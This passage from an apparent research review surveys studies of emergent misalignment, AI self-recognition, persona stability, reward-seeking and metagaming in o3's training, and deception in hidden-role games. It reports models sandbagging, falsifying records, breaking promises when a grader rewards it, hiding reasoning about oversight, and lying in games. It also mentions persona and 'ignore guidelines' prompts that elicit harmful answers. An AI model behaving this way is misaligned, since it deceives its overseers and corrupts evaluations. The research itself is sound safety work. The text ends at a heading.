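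*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether broad misalignment had a shared internal cause. In one 14-billion-parameter Qwen assistant model, four unrelated kinds of harmful training data acted on the same small set of directions in the model's internal activity. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without the harmful training raised the rate as high as 45.4%.

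This is strong evidence that one internal change can shift many traits. But the starting model was already an assistant, so the experiment can't show that the shared directions came from pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) gives some support for that idea. It recorded a pretrained model's internal activity on each test question and used this to predict how aligned the answers would be after narrow fine-tuning. It also found that the misalignment affected some questions much more than others.

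*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning of four open-weight models strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to being an assistant. However, training on human-written documents about relevant subjects did not reliably make the models misaligned, while training on artificial request-response pairs based on the same content did. A trait seems to need to appear in something like the Assistant's own replies before the Assistant takes it on, although the model-generated wording of the artificial pairs may also have contributed.

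Whether the bundle appears can also depend on context. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Dubiński and colleagues found that later harmless training can hide emergent misalignment on general tests, even though it persists on prompts that resemble the original training.

These experiments all test what a model tends to do, and none shows that a malicious character plans better or argues more persuasively than a helpful one. Emergent misalignment could still matter for the timing of risks, because a small amount of training could turn a model's existing abilities towards harmful ends all at once.

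### Recognising its own text

During pretraining, a model only predicts text that others have written. An assistant also reads its own earlier words each time it adds a new one, so it could benefit from recognising them. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of this in how certain a model is about its next token. They measured certainty by entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

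Here p is the probability of each possible next token, and the sum covers all of them. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0, and if ten tokens are equally likely, it is about 2.3 nats. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote as an assistant, its median entropy was 0.02 nats. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, about the entropy of six equally likely tokens.

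Chat replies may be easier to predict than web pages, so this difference alone doesn't show recognition. G. and Lindsey therefore had five assistant models answer the same 20 prompts and measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The Llama base model showed no such reduction on text from its assistant version. The effect was also absent in assistant models with about 2 billion parameters, but reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in those with about 70 billion.

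OLMo's developers publish copies of their models from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the effect appears. It was essentially absent in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-3 base model. After supervised fine-tuning, it appeared only when the text was formatted as the assistant's turn. After direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, it appeared in every format. Reinforcement learning then made it somewhat larger.

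Supervised fine-tuning and DPO don't train a model on text it writes during training, so it's surprising that they are enough to produce the effect. G. and Lindsey suggest a possible reason. Even a base model becomes more certain after reading a run of predictable words. If assistant training makes a model's own replies very predictable to it, this tendency could produce much of the effect without anything we would normally call a self.

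In a second experiment, the researchers asked the model directly whether someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, they requested an explanation of why some food is interesting, forced the reply to begin with "Haggis is", and then asked the question. In five subject areas where the model could usually tell, they replaced the stored information about the open request with information from a request specifically about haggis or the equivalent topic. The model then mostly stopped reporting tampering. It had apparently been comparing the answer with a topic it had chosen before it began to write.

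When given an open request, assistant models also chose the same topic far more consistently than base models did. Settling on a topic in advance is a very simple form of planning, much simpler than revising a plan with dozens of steps, but it is the closest these comparisons come to showing a link between self-recognition and planning.

### Whose text does it recognise?

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) examines which text a model treats as its own. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarised 30 news articles in each of 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then read each summary, either in one of these roles or as the ordinary Assistant, and judged whether it had written the summary.

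As the Assistant, the model claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 and human-written summaries with a probability near zero. But it also claimed the librarian's summaries at 0.89 and its base model's summaries about as confidently as its own, while it claimed the pirate's at only 0.05. So the model seems to recognise text that the Assistant could have written, whether or not the Assistant wrote it.

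The Assistant also seems to serve as a point of comparison for the other roles. When the model played a distinctive role, its judgements depended mostly on how much more predictable a text was to that role than to the Assistant. G. tried 22 other roles in place of the Assistant, and none worked as well across the distinctive roles. This fits with post-training giving one character a special place in the model, but the evidence is correlational and comes from a single model.

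Related experiments test whether models can detect changes to their internal activity. Researchers add the pattern of activity for a concept and ask the model whether it notices anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that base models could not distinguish these trials from ones where nothing had been added. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the rate of false alarms fell to nearly zero only after DPO. DPO also gave the base model some of this ability without supervised fine-tuning.

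Assistant training may hide part of the ability it creates. When the same researchers removed a model's tendency to refuse requests, it detected more of the added concepts. They suspect that training teaches models to deny having internal states. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model normally denied noticing any added concept, although its internal activity contained clear signs of detection. Changing only the prompt, by adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, raised the detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with hardly any more false alarms.

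### Learning to write as an AI

A model's ability to recognise text is different from its knowledge of what it is. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) followed a small OLMo 2 model, with about 1 billion parameters, through four trillion tokens of pretraining and three published stages of post-training. She gave every version the same 40 items. Many only required continuing a story or quotation, which a base model can do.

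The base model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves, mostly in fiction. Of its first-person statements as an AI, 74% came when the prompt asked it to continue a story about a chatbot. At the end of pretraining, only 1.8% of its continuations referred to an AI in the first person. After supervised fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion tokens, the share was 31.1%.

Šekrst also counted phrases in the training data. "As an AI language model" appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a close substitute for the pretraining data and 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning data. At those rates, the model would have been trained on the phrase about 1,100 times during pretraining and about 1,700 times in one pass through the fine-tuning data. These totals are close, but the fine-tuning examples were packed far more densely, came later, and were mostly the assistant's own words.

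The new self-description was shallow. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a direct question, but when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly, it said it was conscious in 19 of 25. When asked to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25. Removing the special formatting that marks the assistant's turn cut the share of answers in which the model referred to itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%.

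A model this small could be much less consistent than a commercial one, but larger models make similar mistakes. Marks and colleagues mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. We would expect such lapses if the Assistant derives largely from human characters.

Developers can quickly train a model to produce the phrase "I am an AI", but the phrase is weak evidence of situational awareness. A model could produce it in every conversation and still be unable to detect whether it was being tested.

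### Do models know how they behave?

More useful self-knowledge would let a model predict its own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this in nine evaluations with twelve model settings, three of which reused a model from the other settings with reasoning switched on. One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed, with a separate rate for each academic subject. The researchers asked the model to predict these rates and calculated the correlation between its predictions and the results.

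| What the model saw | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage in predicting its behaviour. When other models saw the test questions and predicted their own behaviour, the average of their predictions matched the target model's behaviour better (0.35) than the target's own predictions did. In some evaluations, most of the reliable variation in behaviour was specific to each model, so a model could have known much about itself that did not apply to the others.

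The one consistent effect of the first-person question was that, on evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models gave themselves rates about 15 percentage points lower than they gave AI agents in general. Three frontier models were not measurably more accurate about themselves than smaller models, though the uncertainty was too large to rule out a small improvement.

Blandfort and Pawar think these answers reflect a general picture of AI assistants that models can learn from text about such assistants. Neither pretraining nor preference training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved some narrow predictions about itself, but it also changed that behaviour, so the model's self-descriptions were partly out of date.

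The study included no pretrained-only models, so it can't measure how much assistant training added. It shows that even heavily trained assistants have little self-knowledge of this kind. This is compatible with their ability to recognise their own writing, because the information needed to judge a sentence is available while the model processes it, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations isn't recorded anywhere the model can access.

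### How firmly the character holds

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies how stable the Assistant is by comparing it with 275 other roles in three open-weight models. The researchers told each model to play these roles, which include an analyst, a jester and a ghost, while answering 240 questions. For each role, they averaged the model's internal activity over the answers that fitted the role. They did the same for answers in the model's normal voice.

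The Assistant Axis is the difference between two of these averages:

axis = average activity as the Assistant − average activity across the other roles

A reply's position along this axis shows how close the model is to its default character. The axis also closely matches the main way the roles differ.

Much of the Assistant axis seems to exist before assistant training. Lu and colleagues extracted it from instruction-tuned models and used it to steer the corresponding base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When steered towards the Assistant, the base models described more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious purpose. The axis seems to become associated with being an AI during post-training.

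Prompts can move a model along the axis within a single reply. When prompts told the three models to play characters likely to cooperate with harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Without those prompts, they gave harmful answers to the same questions at most 4.5% of the time.

Long conversations can also move a model away from the Assistant without anyone intending it. Lu and colleagues ran simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model's position therefore depends more on what the user has just said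 than on gradual drift.

The angel and demon characters are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers, so distance from the Assistant doesn't measure bad goals. Still, when the researchers kept the model's internal activity from moving too far from the Assistant's usual range, harmful answers to the character prompts fell by nearly 60% without lowering scores on ability tests. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character.

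Marks and colleagues compared goals more directly. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 an easy probability question if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model had to continue the user's text. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal chances. Post-training had added preferences that affected even the text the model wrote as the user.

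Researchers disagree about where such preferences lie. In what Marks and colleagues call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator and only its characters have goals, though the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. The shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, is at the other extreme, with the model having its own goals and merely playing the Assistant. The router view is between the two, with training adding a simple mechanism for choosing characters. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might switch to whichever character holds their attention, even though no single character has that aim.

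The coin test is compatible with more than one of these views, and Marks and colleagues leave the question open. They note that assistants usually continue text outside a chat much as base models do, which counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. They also expect much larger post-training runs could give goals that belong to no character more opportunity to develop.

### One step or several?

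The OLMo studies show when parts of the bundle appear, although each used a different model.

| Model after | First-person AI references (OLMo 2, 1B) | More certain on its own text (OLMo-3, 32B) | Detects added concepts (OLMo-3.1, 32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.8% | No | No, many false alarms |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.1% | Only in the assistant's turn | Not yet reliably |
| DPO | 33.5% | In every format | Moderately, with few false alarms |

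The strict form of the bundling hypothesis, in which everything arrives in one step, is therefore wrong for these models. A weaker form fits better, in which the ordinary series of post-training stages gives a model a way of speaking as an AI, some recognition of its own text and states, and a set of preferences. These can arrive close together because developers run the stages one after another, even if they don't share a single cause. So far, the stages have not produced goals that stay stable under pressure or accurate knowledge of the model's own behaviour.

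The bundled capabilities also fall mostly within situational awareness. None of these comparisons measured whether the same training improved persuasion or long-horizon planning, so they can't show that it brings all three capabilities closer together. Since this training is already standard, it can explain an early jump more easily than a recent one. Any later growth in metagaming, a model's reasoning about how it is graded or overseen, would need another explanation.

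## Following one training run: reasoning about tests and oversight during reinforcement learning

Researchers need copies of a model from different points in training to find out whether metagaming grows during reinforcement learning. They exist for o3, one of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

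### What counts as metagaming

In tabletop games, players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A player might search a room because the organiser spent so long describing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the term for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario it is in.

Evaluation awareness is narrower than metagaming because it requires the model to recognise that it is in a test. A model that obeys an instruction not to use code because a monitor might notice a violation is metagaming, even if it never considers whether it is in a test. The model can also be wrong about the oversight. For example, it might correctly recognise a test of its alignment but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following a dangerous instruction. Some of o3's reasoning used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, so it was unclear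 which one o3 thought it was in.

A second language model judged whether each chain of thought contained metagaming, and the reported rate is the share of samples that it marked as metagaming. In the five environments the researchers examined most closely, nearly every sample with stated awareness of an alignment test also counted as metagaming. The few exceptions seemed to be grading errors.

### What changed during training

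On alignment evaluations, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. These evaluations, which were not part of the reinforcement learning, put the model in situations where it could misbehave, for example by falsifying a report or claiming to have finished an impossible coding task. On capability evaluations, which were difficult engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming, however, increased on both kinds of evaluation.

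In the environment about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the increase there wasn't simply a result of the model writing more.

Another environment tested whether incentives mattered. In one version, the model was told that it was being evaluated and would not be deployed if it scored above a certain threshold, which gave it a possible reason to sandbag, or do badly on purpose. In the other, a score below the threshold would block deployment. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only in the version with an incentive to sandbag. The model was told about the evaluation in both versions, so being told can't explain the difference. Training seems to have made the model more likely to think about the evaluation when this could affect what it should do.

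The model's vocabulary also changed. Words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers needed extensive manual review to notice this. The model also used "Redwood", from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for many things related to testing or deception. A simple search for words like "test" would have missed some of this reasoning. The model also searched its environment more often for a grader that it assumed was there.

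As metagaming increased, the rate of misaligned actions stayed high or rose in many of the alignment environments. But the model did not take on the kind of malicious character seen in emergent misalignment, and it rarely succeeded in cheating on its training tasks during this period. So a model can think much more about how it is judged without a broad change in its persona.

### What later alignment training did

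OpenAI then gave o3 alignment training before releasing it. The table compares the late reinforcement learning checkpoint with the released model in three environments.

| Environment | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not reported |
| Incentive to sandbag | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

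In the first environment, both problems nearly disappeared. The model may have learned to report honestly for good reasons, or it may have still reasoned about oversight but stopped writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell which. In the sandbagging environment, both rates rose, and the model seemed to misbehave at least partly because of what a high score would mean for its deployment or abilities.

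Alignment training can also make a model more aware of tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes alignment training that at least doubled evaluation awareness. Capability training after safety training may also bring back some of the reasoning about rewards that safety training removed. A footnote in OpenAI's version of the metagaming study mentions such an increase, although the researchers did not investigate it in depth.

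Metagaming was much rarer in ordinary use. Automatic flagging followed by manual review confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable. The alignment evaluations deliberately create conflicts that seldom come up in everyday requests, so their high rates are a poor guide to how often a typical user would see this reasoning.

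### Does the model act on what it thinks the grader wants?

A model could reason about graders at length without that reasoning affecting its behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. They tested four checkpoints from the same o3 reinforcement learning run, again without safety training.

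The researchers first gave the model false beliefs by training it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One set of documents might claim that the automatic grader prefers single quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones. A second copy of the model learned the opposite. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and checked which style each copy used.

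The documents had to give the grader preferences that conflicted with someone else's. If a model learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks, it might infer that users like them too and adopt them to please users. When the preferences conflict, the model's choice shows whose preferences influence it more.

The measure is the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

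Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and the other party's preference is always the opposite of the grader's. Log-odds make common and rare behaviours easier to compare, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to change.

The team used the same kind of documents to test honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain tool, but it can finish its work only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

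| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint was very honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty and usually dishonest when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. In each case, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The same pattern appeared in the environment about falsifying records.

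The researchers also averaged the gap for three features of coding style over 14 sets of tasks. This average rose during training whenever the grader was one of the two parties in conflict, but changed comparatively little in conflicts among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. If later checkpoints were just better at absorbing whatever the documents claimed, we would expect the gaps in those other conflicts to grow too. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations and found none that accounted for the rise. But on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, the increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed.

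Their best evidence that training can cause reward-seeking comes from two open-weight models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat. The researchers compared each with its original version on one style feature in short programming tasks. The average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Successful cheating was rare, by contrast, in the part of the o3 run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied.

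### The dispute over the transcripts

The most detailed criticism of the metagaming study is an essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), which mainly objects that a model can't know what lies "outside" a scenario. Suppose two people write nearly identical requests for a computer program. One wants the model to think only about the program, and the other expects it to consider how someone will assess the result. The same thought about grading is then metagaming in the first case and ordinary diligence in the second. To find out which case it is in, the model would have to think about the intentions of the person who wrote the request, who is also outside the scenario.

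In one published transcript, the model has to say whether a piece of text is "part of a process by which developers oversee your behavior". It reasons at length about where the question comes from and tries to remember the dataset. But the wording is ambiguous, and nostalgebraist, also unsure what it meant, looked up the paper behind the dataset to find the intended answer. The question is also explicitly about oversight, so the model's reasoning about oversight is hardly a sign that something has gone wrong.

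One of the study's authors replied in the comments that the concept is clearer in other examples, such as a model that considers hidden monitoring during a task that never mentions any. They said the disputed transcript was meant to show how hard the reasoning is to interpret, and agreed that the study should have explained this. They also called the definition loose and open to improvement, but rejected the suggestion that the study treats all such reasoning as misbehaviour. The study states that metagaming is not harmful in itself.

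In the comments on *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, apparently the same author goes further and compares summarising a chain of thought as one coherent story to reading tea leaves. The reasoning often fits several explanations of an action that cannot all be true.

The objection is a good reason not to take any single rate of metagaming too literally, because a grader who drew the scenario's boundary differently would report a different number. It is weaker against the upward trend, because the requests stayed the same across checkpoints, so their ambiguity can't explain why the model reasoned about oversight more often later on. The reward-seeking experiment avoids the problem almost entirely, since it measures what the model does and doesn't depend on where the scenario ends.

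The two sides also disagree about how often models cheat in ordinary use. According to nostalgebraist, the same models that cheat in evaluations almost never do so on everyday work, perhaps because they can recognise "graded episodes", tasks that look as if someone will score them. The study's author replied that many people do see cheating in normal coding work. Nostalgebraist accepted that this was plausible and compatible with the essay's argument, and also that models adapt to what they think a grader wants. It remains unclear how often models cheat outside tests. A controlled experiment could help by giving a model the same task with and without signs of scoring.

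### Awareness that the model does not write down

The measured rates are based on the model's written chain of thought, so they can miss awareness that affects its behaviour without being written down. Højmark and colleagues describe two examples from Anthropic's reports. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

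The rise from 2% to 20.6% could therefore mean that o3 reasoned about tests more often, or that it wrote down more of the reasoning it was already doing. Training against written metagaming could make the rates even less reliable by teaching the model to hide that reasoning.

### A change in habits or a change in knowledge?

Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that the model did not get significantly better over this part of training at telling whether transcripts came from real use or an evaluation, though it mentioned alignment tests about ten times as often. This counts against a simple increase in knowledge. A footnote in OpenAI's version suggests that the change may be in propensity, meaning what the model tends to do, and not in capability. The reward-seeking experiment also supports this reading, because the documents gave every checkpoint the beliefs about the grader, and later checkpoints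 acted on them more.

This would also fit the idea that reinforcement learning brings out something the model already has. One commenter on *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that models learn about graders in pretraining from text about schools, where people try to work out what will get them good marks. Instructions to solve a problem correctly might activate the concept of a grader, and reinforcement learning might strengthen it because it is useful. Nobody has tested this on the o3 checkpoints.

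Whether the run brought situational awareness closer to planning depends on the threshold used for situational awareness. This part of training barely changed when the model could tell a test from real use, but it brought the model much closer to acting on beliefs about oversight, even though it was training for other tasks. Developers did not have to aim for this, since thinking about how a task is scored can help a model do well on almost any task. Christiano's argument for gradual progress allows for this kind of side effect, although the reward-seeking results look more like a steady increase than a sudden jump.

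The detailed measurements come from a single run, and there is no version of o3 trained without these rewards to compare it with. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that written metagaming also increased in more recent runs, which makes it less likely that o3 was a fluke. The run provides some evidence that task training can increase the use of situational awareness. It provides none about whether persuasion increases too, because neither study measured persuasion at any checkpoint.

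## Games: reasoning models against non-reasoning models in strategy and deception

Hidden-role games require players to plan and persuade in the same episode, so researchers can use them to look for gains in both. Most results come from three games. In Among Us, a few impostors try to kill the crew of a spaceship without getting caught. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, the killers attack at night, and by day everyone argues about whom to vote out. In Avalon, as *AVCORP* (2026) describes it, three good and two evil players choose teams for quests over at most five rounds, and the first side to win three quests wins the game. The good players share evidence, while the evil players fabricate it to hide their roles.

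### One game, several skills

Suppose an impostor in Among Us is alone with a crewmate in a storage room. Before it kills, it should plan for who might walk in and where it will be when someone finds the body. At the meeting that follows, it has to keep track of what the others know. If another player saw it near the storage room, it can't claim to have been at the far end of the ship. It has to tell a false story that fits what that player saw and that enough of the others believe.

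A win rate combines all of these skills. Suppose an impostor wins only if it escapes unseen and then survives the meeting. If it escapes 80% of the time and survives 50% of the meetings that follow, it wins 40% of its games. An impostor with those two rates swapped also wins 40%. Training that raised the first impostor's escape rate to 100% would raise its win rate to 50% without making it a better liar.

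Other players and the software around the models also affect the result. Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Survival* that a player can win despite poor decisions because its teammates are strong. *Lies We Can See* (2026) warns that when researchers use one fixed set of prompts, memory and planning modules, their findings may come from that set-up and not from the language models.

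### Three ways to compare

The cleanest comparison keeps a model's weights the same and switches its reasoning on and off. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used this design on five frontier models and found that reasoning can't always be switched off completely. The lowest setting for Gemini 3 Flash still allows a little reasoning, and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro lacks even that setting.

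This design also measures only what longer thinking adds at run time. A reasoning model with its reasoning switched off has still been through reasoning training, so the comparison misses any changes that training made to how the model answers without reasoning.

Matched pairs, which share a base model but differ in post-training, can capture both effects, but developers rarely change only one thing between two releases. Leaderboards of unrelated models are even weaker evidence, because reasoning models also tend to be newer and larger and to come from richer companies.

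Most of the evidence from hidden-role games is of this weakest kind.

### Separate ratings for deceiving and detecting

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, each with five crewmates and two impostors. The models received only the rules, with no examples of deception or advice to deceive. Crewmates won by finishing their tasks or voting out both impostors. Impostors won by outnumbering the crew or by lasting 50 steps.

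The researchers gave each model two ratings based on the Elo system from chess, one for its games as an impostor and one for its games as a crewmate. The impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rc − Ri)/400))

where Ri is its own rating and Rc is the crew's average. After the game, its rating changes by 32 × (result − E), with a result of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 against a crew averaging 1,500 has an expected chance of 64%. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

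Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 had much higher deception ratings than the other models. Smaller and non-reasoning models detected deception about as well as frontier models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that advances in frontier models improve deception more than detection.

The first half of this result is more convincing than the second. A crewmate is one of five and has one vote, so even a perfect detective can lose if it fails to convince the others, whereas an impostor is one of two and has much more influence on the outcome. A crew can also win by finishing its tasks without detecting anyone. We would therefore expect detection ratings to be similar even if the models differed a lot in their ability to spot a liar.

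Reasoning training may not be the only cause either. In a separate set of 400 games between two non-reasoning models, the much larger Llama 3.3 did better as an impostor and Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. The 18 models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, as well as DeepSeek-R1 and a version of DeepSeek-V3. But the main analysis compares all the models trained with reinforcement learning on tasks against all those that weren't, so it doesn't isolate what reasoning adds.

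### Scoring each skill separately

Song and colleagues tested models on decisions from more than 80 televised Werewolf games between people, instead of measuring win rates. At each key moment, the model saw the public information and chose among nine options. The correct option was based on what the best player on the winning side did. The model also had to vote and guess which players were on the other side.

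The table compares DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3.1. The two are related, but V3.1 is newer and differs in more than reasoning training, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of what reasoning training does.

| Skill | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring roles and intentions | 0.442 | 0.516 |
| Choosing the best strategy | 0.674 | 0.676 |
| Recognising or carrying out deception | 0.456 | 0.539 |
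| Choosing a persuasive statement | 0.740 | 0.778 |
| Weighing alternative actions | 0.462 | 0.561 |
| Voting as the best player did | 0.685 | 0.642 |
| Naming the opponents | 0.586 | 0.434 |

R1 did better on most of the multiple-choice questions but much worse at naming its opponents. Strategy hardly differed, and the gap in voting was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. If reasoning training caused these differences, its effects were very uneven within a single game.

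"Detection" also seems to cover more than one skill. R1 was better at picking the right interpretation of another player from nine options and worse at producing a full list of suspects. The persuasion score is similarly limited, because choosing a good argument from a list is easier than writing one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but it may have had an advantage because it helped write the questions.

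In a further test, the researchers rewrote the players' speeches as neutral summaries. R1's score on votes and opponents rose by about 7%, which suggests that it had been taking some of the rhetoric at face value.

Longer thinking doesn't necessarily correct misplaced trust. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B judge sources of information, with thinking on and off. Sources that sounded methodical won trust even when their statistics were impossible. On the paper's index, sources with impossible statistics scored within 0.03 of those with valid ones, for every model in both modes. The test wasn't a game and nobody argued back, but it compared the same models with and without thinking, and it agrees with the Among Us result that reasoning does little to improve detection.

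### How models mislead

A high impostor rating doesn't show what kind of deception a model uses. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2 and had another model classify what the players said. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were equivocation (vague or noncommittal language that is technically true but misleading) and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened" counts as equivocation if the speaker has just killed someone there.

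Neither the kind of deception nor the amount of talk predicted who won. Crews did better when their discussions led to ejections. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to suspicion, but those games may just have had more meetings, and so more statements of every kind.

*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found cruder lies in three newer models. Its game has five crew members and one impostor, and it records where every player is at each moment. A language model extracts the claims from each discussion, and a program checks them against this record. About 22% of the impostors' checkable claims were false. Most of the false claims flatly contradicted the record, and almost none were slight distortions of the truth.

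The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Milkowski and Weninger counted deceptive statements of every kind, while Yuan and colleagues counted only claims specific enough to check, which leaves out most vague language. The models also differ too much for us to attribute the contrast to reasoning training.

Each model in QUACK played 90 games as the impostor and 90 as the crew.

| Result | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
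|---|---|---|---|
| Wins as impostor | 13.3% | 32.2% | 27.8% |
| Wins as crew | 74.4% | 71.1% | 81.1% |
| Crew's false claims about places and sightings | 11.5% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
| Crew's unsupported accusations | 9.6% | 12.2% | 12.1% |
| Impostor ejected after a checkable lie | 58.4% | 80.4% | 86.8% |

An accusation counts as unsupported if the accuser had seen nothing to justify it and nobody had already named that player in the same meeting. GPT-5.5 won the most games as crew, although about one in six of its claims about places and sightings was false. Claude Opus 4.7 made the fewest false claims of this kind but was the worst at getting liars ejected. Gemini 3.1 Pro won the most games as impostor and the fewest as crew. It won only four more games than GPT-5.5 as impostor, so that difference could easily be due to chance, but Claude's low number of impostor wins probably isn't.

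Three models are too few to estimate how closely these skills are related in general, but a single ranking would clearly misdescribe these three. Planning also varied separately from accurate speech. When the researchers removed GPT-5.5's map images and left only a text summary, it completed its tasks less efficiently and games lasted longer, but it kept making the same kinds of false claims.

### Tournaments and cooperation

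*MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams and four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. The Mafia rankings were a poor measure of deception because an agent could rise by following the rules while others broke them. The top agent in the division for small models made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129, and those errors led to forfeits in 61. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, instead of the normal 8 to 12.

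Agents generally won more often as Mafia than as villagers, who have to detect the Mafia with less information. Scaffolding helped the villagers most, and they also had more room to improve. One team raised its villagers' win rate from 16% to 60%, while its Mafia players won 88% to 96% of the time.

The other three games test different skills. In Colonel Blotto, each player divides troops between battlefields without knowing the opponent's choice. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue that a partner must interpret. In the three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents talk and then each secretly decides whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others.

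An 8-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning came first overall in these three games, ahead of entries that prompted GPT-5. It was strongest in Colonel Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma, while another small model had a higher rating in Codenames. So reinforcement learning can improve strategy, negotiation and cooperation in one model. But its developers built these skills deliberately by training it on game play. This result doesn't show whether training on mathematics or code would have the same effect.

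Training also made some agents less cooperative. One team's fine-tuned agents ended up always betraying each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scoring may have encouraged this. The player with the highest total received +1 and the others −1, so cooperating benefited an agent only if it helped that agent win. The result doesn't mean that trained models would refuse to cooperate when a group shares the reward.

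### Ability or willingness?

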